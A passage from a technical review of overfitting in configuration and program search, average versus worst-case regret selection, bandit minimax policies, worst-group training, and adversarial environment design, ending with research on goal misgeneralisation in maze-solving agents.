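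| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples | 47% lower | 34% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 25% lower | 27% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 38% lower | 39% lower |

Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but in the fitted model the odds stopped rising after about three quarters of the 500 configurations. Schneider and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation, a method that models how the score depends on the settings to decide what to try next. The rule decides when to stop by comparing a confidence bound from this model with the variance of the cross-validation score. It lowered relative overtuning by about 24% in the runs that overtuned.

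They consider this a small benefit. The test used only five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild, and stopping early can prevent the search from finding a better configuration. The rule also has to estimate the variance of a cross-validation score, for which no unbiased estimator exists.

Another option is to draw a new random split of the data for each configuration, so that no single split decides the whole search. Over all settings, this reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. But when each configuration was scored on a single split using the area under the ROC curve, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23%. The selected configurations also did better on the test data, even though the gap between their validation and test scores widened.

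A more cautious method, from 1997, estimates how many configurations a search can compare before it begins to overfit, then picks from a chosen percentile of the scores instead of taking the best. According to Schneider and colleagues, this works well when scores are noisy but is too conservative when they are not.

### Re-scoring programs written by language models

Held-out problems do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, Sheneman (2026) had a language model write programs that forecast influenza in the United States. An optimiser fitted each program's numerical parameters to past data, and the search selected programs by their errors on held-out flu seasons. To save time, the search allowed only 60 fitting steps per program.

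With 60 fitting steps, the winning program appeared to beat a standard epidemic model written by hand. When Sheneman gave both 300 steps, the advantage disappeared. Their errors were 0.0148 and 0.0149 on the validation seasons, and both were 0.0181 on the test seasons. Sheneman's explanation is that the short fitting procedure acted as regularisation that favoured the more flexible program. Testing on more flu seasons with 60 steps might have shown the same false advantage. Re-scoring the finalists with all 300 steps takes little compute because there are few of them.

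In a second search, for programs that predict how batteries lose capacity, the advantage remained after re-scoring. On artificial data with a known mechanism, the best program had an error of 0.0111 after 300 steps, compared with 0.0143 for a hand-written model of the true form. On 117 real batteries, the selected program had an error of 0.034 when predicting from early in a battery's life, compared with 0.057 for the best hand-written model. On the easier task of predicting from more of the battery's history, the two tied at 0.051. Another evolved program reached 0.027 on this task but did poorly on the harder one. Sheneman used the harder task to choose between the two evolved programs, so the selected program's 0.034 may somewhat understate its true error.

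A lower score on new problems is not always a sign of overfitting. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, searched for programs that combine small language models and ordinary code to solve programming and tool-use problems. The program selected on 60 examples scored 82.3% on them and 77.6% on 73 new ones. To find out whether the selection had caused the drop, Bhat also scored the other programs the search had kept, a pool of 213 with only 23 distinct behaviours.

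| Problems | Selected program | Average of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, selection examples | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Tool use, new examples | 74.6% | 50.2% |
| Programming, selection examples | 90.0% | 63.9% |
| Programming, new examples | 81.7% | 56.9% |

The selected program kept its full score on tool use while the pool's average fell by 8.3 points. On programming, the program's score fell by 8.3 points and the pool's average by 7.0. Bhat attributes the fall mainly to harder problems, since the new programming examples included some from a more advanced series of contests.

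The pool is an imperfect control, because its programs also survived a search on known examples and may have overfitted them. With 73 new examples, the standard error of the selected program's score could be as large as 5 points, about the size of the fall. The result is good evidence that the selected program was better than the average survivor on new problems, but it cannot rule out a few points of overfitting.

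Bhat also tested how many examples were needed to identify the program that scored best on the full set of 109. In the original order, the program leading after 10 examples scored 81.4% on the full set, only 0.2 points below the best program's 81.6%, but the best program did not join the leading group until 100 examples. In random orders, 70 examples were always enough. The test probably makes identification look easier than it is, because the examples used for ranking were among the 109 that defined the best program.

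## Choosing by worst-case instead of average regret

With restrictions, penalties and held-out problems, the goal is still low average regret. Maes and colleagues also proposed selecting the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

### The two rules

Let R(π, P) be the expected regret of policy π on problem P, averaged over runs, and let q(P) be the share of future problems that are like P. Average-regret selection minimises

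the sum over all problems of q(P) × R(π, P)

while worst-case selection minimises

the largest R(π, P) over all problems considered

Suppose policy A has a regret of 1 on 99% of problems and 60 on the other 1%, while policy B has a regret of 2 on every problem. A's average regret is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.59, so selecting by average regret gives A. A's largest regret is 60 and B's is 2, so selecting by worst-case regret gives B.

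Choosing B adds 0.41 to the average regret per problem, but its regret is 2 on every problem considered, however common each one is. If hard problems make up a share q of future problems, A's average regret is 1 + 59q, which exceeds 2 once q is above 1.7%. Worst-case selection therefore protects against distribution mismatch when the same problems return with different frequencies, but not when problems appear that nobody considered.

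Worst-case selection has to use regret rather than reward. Average regret and average reward rank policies the same way, but the lowest reward usually comes from a problem on which no policy can do well, such as a bandit whose arms almost never give a reward. Comparing policies by their lowest reward therefore does little to identify the better one.

### The best possible worst case for bandits

In a bandit problem with K arms, T plays and rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is of order √(KT).

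A rough calculation for two arms shows where the square root comes from. Let Δ be the difference between the arms' mean rewards. Each play of the worse arm loses Δ on average, so a policy can lose at most TΔ over T plays. To tell the arms apart, it must play the worse one about 1/Δ² times, losing about 1/Δ in total. The regret is therefore roughly the smaller of TΔ and 1/Δ. This is largest when Δ = 1/√T, where both equal √T. With 10,000 plays, the hardest bandits have arms that differ by about 0.01. If the difference is much larger, the policy soon finds the better arm, and if it is much smaller, the policy loses little by choosing the worse one.

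Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (2009), quote an earlier proof that every policy has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some bandit. They then give a policy called MOSS, whose regret is at most 49 × √(KT) on every bandit. MOSS plays the arm with the highest value of

r + √(max(ln(T/(K × n)), 0) / n)

where r is the arm's mean reward so far and n is the number of times the policy has played it. This resembles UCB1, but the bonus disappears once an arm has had its equal share of the plays, T/K. With two arms and 100 plays, an arm's bonus is 0.40 after 10 plays and zero after 50. The corresponding guarantee for UCB1 is larger than √(KT) by a factor of √(ln T), or about 3 for 10,000 plays.

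These guarantees are weak for short games. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) proves a smaller limit, (K − 1) + 17 × √(KT), for a version of MOSS with a smaller bonus. For two arms and 100 plays, this limit is 241, although no policy can lose more than 100. Random play loses at most T/2, and the limit is below that only in games of more than about 2,300 plays.

A policy with a good worst case can also do worse than another policy on most problems. Audibert and Bubeck expect UCB1 to beat MOSS in very long games on any bandit whose arms clearly differ, because MOSS's guarantee has an extra factor of K there. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), finding a policy that always improves on both MOSS and one of its rivals was still an open problem.

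According to Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, the 2018 policy ADA-UCB has the best possible order of worst-case regret and is also optimal in very long games on a fixed bandit. But they prove that ADA-UCB, MOSS and seven related policies can vary so much from run to run in how often they play each arm that the usual confidence intervals for the arms' mean rewards are unreliable. This matters in a clinical trial, for example, where the researchers also want to know how well each treatment works. UCB1 does not have this problem.

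### Good averages that hide failures

Experiments with language models show how a good average can hide a policy's failures. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to play five-armed bandits. For each model, it kept the version saved during training that had the lowest cumulative regret, which is a form of average-regret selection.

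They tested the models and several standard policies on 64 bandits for 300 plays each. They measured the average reward and how often a policy never played the best arm again after a certain point. The table gives some results for models trained and tested on normally distributed rewards.

| Policy | Average reward per play | Best arm never played from play 150 on |
|---|---|---|
| Always play the arm with the best average so far (greedy) | 1.01 | 25.0% |
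| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0% |
| UCB1 with a small bonus | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Larger model, untrained | 0.79 | 0% |
| Larger model, trained to match UCB1's choices | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| Smaller model, trained to reduce regret | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| Smaller model, trained to match UCB1's choices | 0.95 | 17.2% |

The greedy policy and Thompson sampling earned almost the same average reward, but the greedy policy gave up on the best arm in 16 of the 64 bandits and Thompson sampling in none. The larger trained model gave up in 6 and UCB1 in 3, a difference that could be chance. One version of the smaller model gave up in 11 and the other in 1, which is much harder to explain by chance. The version that gave up in 11 had the higher average reward.

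These percentages show a risk that the average reward does not. They are not worst-case regrets, because a policy that gives up on the best arm loses little reward if it settles on one that is nearly as good.

The larger model's written reasoning shows how this happened. UCB1's bonus grows with the logarithm of the total number of plays, so the algorithm eventually returns to every arm. In 98% of its explanations, the model used a formula that replaced the total number of plays with the number of plays of that one arm. With the bonus that Chen and colleagues used for UCB1, an arm with two plays has a bonus of 0.70 at play 50 and 0.84 at play 300. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so an arm that starts badly may never be played again.

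This worked well on average because most of the training bandits had one clearly better arm. When Chen and colleagues made the rewards noisier without moving the arms' means further apart, the trained models did poorly.

### Hard problems missing from the sample

Worst-case selection chooses B over A only if the training set includes a problem on which A fails. A random sample of 100 training problems contains no such problem with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A then has a regret of 1 on every training problem and B has 2, so average-case and worst-case selection both choose A.

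| Hard problems among the 100 | Probability | Average-regret selection | Worst-case selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | A | A |
| One | 37% | A | B |
| Two or more | 26% | B | B |

With 1% of problems being hard, it takes 299 training problems to reduce the probability of including no hard ones to 5%. If only 0.1% were hard, it would take about 3,000.

A larger candidate set makes this worse. Suppose there are ten policies like A, each failing on its own 1% of problems, and one policy like B. With 100 training problems, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has no failures in training. That policy's largest training regret is then 1, so worst-case selection prefers it to B. This is the same kind of overfitting as before, except that the search now favours policies that avoided hard problems by luck.

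A short calculation shows how the risk depends on the number of candidates:

1. Take one policy, fixed in advance, and N training problems. The probability that more than a share p of new problems would give it a higher regret than its worst training regret is at most (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any of M policies is at most M × (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p.

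With 100 training problems, p is 3% for a single policy and 13.5% for the 99,020 formulas in the bandit search. The selected formula's regret might therefore exceed its worst training regret, by any amount, on up to 13.5% of new problems. With 10,000 training problems, p falls to 0.14% for the same formulas.

### Noise in the largest score

Worst-case regret is also harder to estimate than average regret when scores are noisy. Suppose B's expected regret is 2 on every problem, its measured regret varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and the search runs it once on each of 100 problems. Its mean measured regret will be about 2, with a standard error of 0.5. But the largest of 100 normally distributed errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so B's largest measured regret will be around 14.5.

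Policy C, by contrast, has an expected regret of 6 on every problem, but a standard deviation of only 1 between runs. Its largest measured regret will be around 8.5. Worst-case selection will almost always choose C, even though its expected regret is three times B's on every problem, while average-regret selection will almost always choose B. Averaging repeated runs solves this, but reducing the error in B's largest score to 1 takes about 158 runs on each problem, or nearly 16,000 in total.

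*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) removes this upward bias by using one set of simulations to find the worst case and an independent set to measure it. If the first set is small, the problem chosen as the worst case may be the wrong one, and its measured regret will then tend to be lower than the true worst-case regret.

Averaging regret within each type of problem and taking the largest of these averages also reduces the noise, because luck partly cancels out within each type. This requires knowing the types, and a rare type may still have too few problems for a reliable average.

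### When a candidate fits every training problem

If a candidate has no regret on any training problem, its average and worst-case training regret are both zero. No other candidate can do better by either measure, so switching from average to worst-case regret does not help. A policy that memorises the training problems can come close to zero regret on all of them.

The best evidence comes from supervised learning, where large neural networks often fit every training example. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

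- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 photographs of water birds and land birds, mostly shown against matching backgrounds. Only 56 show a water bird on land.
- **CelebA** has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction, but in 1,521 pairs the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

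"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" divides each dataset into groups by the combination of right answer and misleading clue. One group, for example, is water birds pictured on land. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average loss of the group where that average is highest.

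With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every group of the training data. The table shows their accuracy on new examples from the worst group, and what happened when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, standard | Worst-group training, standard | Ordinary training, stopped early | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
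| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, worst-group training made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI but helped on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues still describe it as performing similarly to average-loss training overall.

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, since it prevents the network from fitting every example. The training objective determines which examples the network fits worse. Ordinary training reduced accuracy most on the smallest groups, so early stopping alone made worst-group accuracy much lower on two of the datasets. Worst-group training kept accuracy fairly high in every group. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues found that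 worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4.

Even with regularisation, models overfitted more on small groups. In one Waterbirds network, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a penalty of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of examples and C is a constant, which makes training concentrate more on small groups. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It would have no effect in ordinary training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

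### Later tests of worst-group training

Later work found that much of this improvement does not require worst-group training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 50 combinations of settings for each method, choosing the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out examples. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far more than Sagawa and colleagues had found. Worst-group training reached 87.1% and 86.9%.

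An even simpler method did about as well. It discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 photographs, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. Worst-group training was clearly better only on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 68.9%.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested making the final choice by average accuracy on the held-out examples instead of worst-group accuracy. Across four datasets, this lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 15.6 points. When both methods used worst-group selection, worst-group training improved on ordinary training by only 7.0 points. Choosing among finalists by their worst case, on data that none of them had fitted, therefore mattered more than training for the worst case.

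This works only if the held-out data contain enough of the rare cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods, including worst-group training, with little data and very few examples from the smallest groups. They kept these groups just as rare in the held-out data, as they would be in many medical applications. They found that this shortage made it unreliable to choose a model or tune its settings.

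### Calculating the worst case without a sample

These difficulties all arise because the search looks for the worst case in a sample. No sample is needed when the whole family of problems is known. Someone who knows which problems A fails on can test A on one of them, even if they occur only 1% or 0.01% of the time. The proof for MOSS covers every bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and uses no training problems, so it cannot overfit.

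For short games, a computer can do something similar for any policy. Take a deterministic policy for ten plays on two arms that pay 0 or 1:

1. The policy can meet only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of rewards, so a program can calculate its expected regret on a given bandit exactly, without any noise.
2. The program does this for a grid of bandits, with both success probabilities going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. This makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 bandits.
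3. Every other bandit has success probabilities within 0.005 of a bandit on the grid. Such a small change can alter the expected regret over ten plays by at most about 0.33.

A policy's regret on any two-armed bandit of this kind is therefore at most its largest regret on the grid plus 0.33. This bound holds for every candidate at once, however many there are. Memorising 100 bandits doesn't help a policy, because its regret on all the others counts too.

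The method becomes impractical when many numbers describe each problem. With ten numbers instead of two, the same grid would have about 10²⁰ points, so the only option is to search for hard problems.

Selecting by the true worst case can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose one policy has a regret of 2.0 on every problem, and another has 2.1 on one problem in a million and 0.1 on all the others. Worst-case selection picks the first, although hardly anyone would want it.

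### Between the average and the worst case

A compromise is to take the worst case over a set of plausible problem distributions instead of over single problems. The set is usually written Γ, and the rule selects the policy for which

the largest average regret under any distribution in Γ

is smallest. Statisticians call this Γ-minimax, and Qiu and Luedtke trace it to a proposal by Robbins in 1951. If Γ contains a single distribution, the rule is average-regret selection. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule is worst-case selection, because the least favourable distribution then puts all its weight on the hardest problem.

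In the example, suppose nobody knows exactly how common A's hard problems are, but everyone agrees that their share is at most q. A's largest average regret is then 1 + 59q. With q = 1% this is 1.59 and the rule chooses A. With q = 5% it is 3.95 and the rule chooses B. The choice now depends on judging which frequencies are plausible, which is often easier than estimating the frequency exactly.

Γ can also be a set of distributions close to the training sample. Suppose each of N training problems starts with a weight of 1/N, and an opponent may change the weights as long as they still add up to 1 and the squares of the changes add up to at most (k/N)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the opponent can raise a policy's average regret to at most

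mean training regret + k × standard error

and can reach this limit if no weight has to become negative. This is the uncertainty penalty from an earlier section. Sagawa and colleagues likewise note that worst-case training over distributions very close to the sample acts as a regulariser. In this form, worst-case selection does help against overfitting.

Suppose one of the 100 training problems is hard for A. A's mean training regret is 1.59 and its standard error is 0.59, so with k = 2 its penalised score is 2.76 and the rule chooses B. The opponent has in effect raised the share of hard problems from 1% to 3%. If the sample contains no hard problems, A's score is 1 with a standard error of zero, and the rule chooses A, because the opponent can only change the weights of problems that are in the sample.

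### Training against a generator of hard problems

Formulas for Γ-minimax rules exist only in simple cases, so Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, had two neural networks compete to find one. Their rules make predictions from a dataset instead of choosing actions, and the prediction error takes the place of regret. One network is the prediction rule, and the other generates problems. Training repeats the following steps:

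1. Draw a problem from the generator, simulate a dataset from it, and calculate the error of the prediction rule.
2. Adjust the prediction rule slightly to reduce the error.
3. Draw another problem and dataset, and adjust the generator slightly to increase the error.

Every step uses newly simulated data, so there is no fixed set of training problems to memorise.

A sensible prediction should not depend on the order of the observations or on whether a length is in metres or feet, so Luedtke and colleagues also restricted the candidate set to rules that meet these requirements. They prove that, under certain conditions on Γ and the candidate set, the best of these rules has the same worst case as the best rule overall.

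The tests included linear prediction problems with ten input variables and 100 observations. When only one variable mattered and its effect was as strong as the tests allowed, the learned rule had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the lasso, a standard method for such problems. When the effect was weaker, with a random strength, the learned rule's error rose to 0.11, while the lasso's stayed at 0.06.

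Caution does not explain the second result, because a cautious rule should have the lower maximum error. Over these two tests, the lasso's larger error was 0.06 and the learned rule's was 0.11. If Γ included both kinds of problem, training had not found the rule with the lowest maximum error. Luedtke and colleagues also suspect this, because a rule trained on datasets of 500 observations did better on the weaker effects, with an error of 0.07, than the one trained specifically for 100. When five variables mattered, the learned rules did at least as well as the lasso at the sample size they were trained for.

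Qiu and Luedtke use a growing list of problems instead of a generator. They start with 2,000 problems and train a rule against the least favourable of the distributions over the list that fit the prior knowledge. They then run a random search for plausible problems on which the current rule does badly, add about 1,000 of these to the list, and train again. They prove that the rules approach the Γ-minimax rule if the list eventually comes close to every possible problem and some further conditions hold.

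The method was tested on a prediction problem from ecology and other fields. Given a sample of 100 observations, the rule has to predict how many new categories, such as species, will appear among the next 200. The correct average number of new categories was 48. The table shows how the error depended on the assumptions the rule could use about this average.

| Rule | Plausible range (at least 95% probability) | Mean squared error |
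|---|---|---|
| Γ-minimax, strong prior knowledge | 40 to 55 | 22 |
| Γ-minimax, weak prior knowledge | 30 to 65 | 56 |
| Γ-minimax, almost no prior knowledge | 20 to 75 | 76 |
| Better of two existing methods | none | 146 |

A smaller Γ gave a better rule here, but all three ranges contained the correct value. The guarantee would not have applied if the range had excluded it. Prior knowledge helped less on a second problem, where the existing method already had nearly the best possible worst case. With almost no prior knowledge, the new rule did slightly worse than the existing method on the actual population.

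In these experiments, Qiu and Luedtke stopped the search once newly added problems raised the estimated worst case by no more than 2%. They warn that this kind of criterion can end the search too early. If the added problems happen to be easy, the estimated worst case stops rising even though the decision rule still does badly on problems the search has not found.

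## Searching for the problems on which a policy fails

Each of the 169 squares in a small maze can be open or blocked, which gives more than 10⁵⁰ possible layouts. That is too many to check, so worst-case selection depends on searching for problems on which the policy fails. Such searches usually run during training, so that the policy learns from each problem soon after the search finds it.

### A second agent as the standard of comparison

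In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained one neural network to build mazes for another. In this approach, which they call unsupervised environment design, the developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and a program selects the settings to train on.

Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks. The protagonist is the policy the developer wants to use, the antagonist is a second policy for the same task, and the adversary builds the mazes. Training repeats these steps:

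1. The adversary places a start, a goal and up to 50 walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The program adjusts the protagonist to reduce this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to increase it.

The antagonist is there because true regret depends on the best possible reward, which is usually unknown.

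An adversary that minimised the protagonist's reward could wall off the goal. The protagonist cannot learn from such a maze, because every policy earns nothing in it. The protagonist's regret is zero there, since no other policy could have done better, and the estimated regret is also zero, since the antagonist fails too. An adversary that maximises estimated regret therefore gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve.

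The adversary gains most from the easiest mazes that the protagonist fails. Reaching the goal after M of T permitted steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist receives 0.93 for a 20-step path and 0.64 for a 100-step path, so a protagonist that fails both mazes has more regret in the one with the shorter path. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

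Dennis and colleagues also use small examples to show how the selection rules differ. Suppose policy A earns 0 on both of two problems, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Choosing by worst-case reward gives A, since its lowest reward is 0 and B's is −1. But A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so choosing by worst-case regret gives B.

In another example, one policy earns 75 on each of five problems, while others each earn 100 on four problems and 0 on the remaining one. Average reward favours the others, which average 80, but worst-case regret selects the policy that earns 75 on every problem.

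Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the largest regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

### What holds at equilibrium

The three networks are playing a game. It is in a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing alone. At any such equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze:

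1. The protagonist could copy the antagonist, which would make the estimated regret zero. Since no change would help it, the estimate must already be zero or less.
2. The adversary could not increase the estimate by building a different maze. The estimate is therefore zero or less in every maze.

This guarantee means little if the antagonist performs poorly. For example, both agents may fail every long maze. The adversary then gains nothing by building one, so the antagonist never practises on one. A stronger result assumes that the antagonist and the adversary could not gain even by changing their strategies together. The protagonist's largest regret is then as small as any policy can make it. Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

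The tests used mazes that people had designed to be difficult. The table gives success rates for five trained policies per method, with ten attempts each.

| Training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Built to maximise estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Built to minimise reward | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was clearly better but still failed most attempts. With only five policies per method, one or two unusually good policies could account for much of the difference.

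Dennis and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed antagonist with whichever agent in a group did best in the current maze. They found that two versions of this did worse than PAIRED, and suggest that an adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

### Storing and editing hard problems

Later methods often don't use an adversary network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes prioritised level replay, which draws random problems and keeps those with high estimated regret for training. ACCEL, an extension, also makes small edits to the stored problems. According to *SPADE* (2026), replay produces training problems comparable in quality to PAIRED's with less computation.

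These methods still have to estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that regret cannot be computed exactly in complex environments because doing so requires the optimal policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging problems, and that identifying them becomes harder as the environment grows. Their own estimate, combined with more frequent feedback to the network that builds the problems, consistently outperformed existing methods.

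PAIRED's estimate of regret can be biased upward because it uses the antagonist's best run out of several, which tends to overstate the antagonist's expected reward. The best of many scores overstates the winner's quality for the same reason. If rewards are partly random, the estimated regret can therefore stay above zero even when the protagonist has nothing left to learn.

### When the largest regret cannot fall

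Even exact regret can direct training to problems from which the agent can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

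An agent that knew which maze it was in would earn 1. An agent that guesses earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in each maze. Always going left would reduce the regret to 0 in one maze but increase it to 2 in the other. The largest regret therefore cannot fall below 1.

We can also include ordinary mazes, in which a policy earns 0.9 for success and nothing for failure, so its regret is at most 0.9. The table compares two policies that both guess in the T-mazes.

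| Policy | Regret in T-mazes | Regret in ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Worst-case selection ranks the two policies equally. An adversary that maximises regret also builds only T-mazes from then on, so a policy that cannot yet solve ordinary mazes gets no more training on them.

Beukman and colleagues propose applying the worst-case rule repeatedly:

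1. Find a policy with the smallest possible largest regret, and note which problems the adversary used.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history that can arise on those problems.
3. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining problems, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every problem.

Each round leaves the regret on earlier problems unchanged and cannot increase the largest regret on the remaining ones. In the example, the first round fixes guessing as the policy's behaviour in the T-mazes, and the second trains the policy on ordinary mazes. The resulting policy may still not have the lowest achievable regret on the later problems, because the behaviour fixed in step 2 can also affect its regret on them.

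They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers. Pulling the right lever earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. The adversary can hide which lever is right, which also makes both rewards ten times larger. The best policy can then only guess, so its regret is about 19.7. Always pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible gives a regret of only 2.

Prioritised replay, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on games with hidden answers. It succeeded in about 1 in 64 of these games, as expected from guessing, and did no better than chance even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi did equally well when the answer was hidden and chose correctly every time when it was visible.

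The same thing happened with simulated robots when some training problems required guessing an arbitrary action. A four-legged robot trained by prioritised replay scored −50 on ordinary walking, compared with 257 for one trained by ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests so that no policy could remove all the regret. They acknowledge that this kind of stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every problem. Inaccurate regret estimates may also have reduced stalling by keeping other problems in training. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories could have arisen on earlier problems, which is a practical limitation.

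One alternative is to train on problems that the agent solves only some of the time, a property that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* calls "learnability". This could still include the T-mazes, because an agent that guesses solves them half of the time.

### Goals that differ only on rare problems

Some failures are rare in training but common in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all training mazes, so a policy that always goes to that corner does well in training but ignores the cheese when it is somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal instead of the true one.

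A distinguishing problem is one on which some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. If only 1% of training problems are distinguishing and rewards lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the proxy goal reduces the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore return a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere.

In theory, minimising the largest regret rules this out. When policies can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret on every maze. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on average, whatever the distribution of future mazes. The guarantee is weaker when a policy cannot tell some mazes apart, because some regret is then unavoidable. It also assumes that the search can find or build the distinguishing mazes and that the reward in them is correct.

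The experiments compared training on random mazes with prioritised replay and ACCEL. The proportion of distinguishing mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. There were three tasks:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests and needs one key for each. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests. In distinguishing mazes, which have 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spare ones.

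In Cheese in the Corner, random training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower proportions. Random training also needed about 10% in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every proportion above zero, even the lowest, at which a million random mazes contain only about ten distinguishing ones. Once ACCEL had found one, it could fill its store with edited copies.

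These copies kept the property that made a maze distinguishing, but the edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL succeeded even at 0%. Prioritised replay can't, because it stores only mazes that the random generator has produced.

Random training failed when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, even though it probably saw around 15,000 of them over about 6,100 rounds of 256 parallel simulations with newly generated mazes. The distinguishing mazes had too little influence on the average. Longer training helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, random training gradually learned the right goal at 0.1%, but at lower proportions even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per step, because they also had to evaluate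 mazes for storage.

Regret-based training failed when the estimate of regret was poor. The best possible reward in a maze is usually unknown, so the usual estimate uses the highest reward the policy has earned there instead. In Keys and Chests, the policy rarely does well by chance in a maze with only three chests, so this highest reward is too low and the estimated regret is too small. ACCEL did worse than random training with this estimate, but it succeeded when a program calculated the best possible reward exactly.

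Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested selecting mazes by low reward instead of high regret. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

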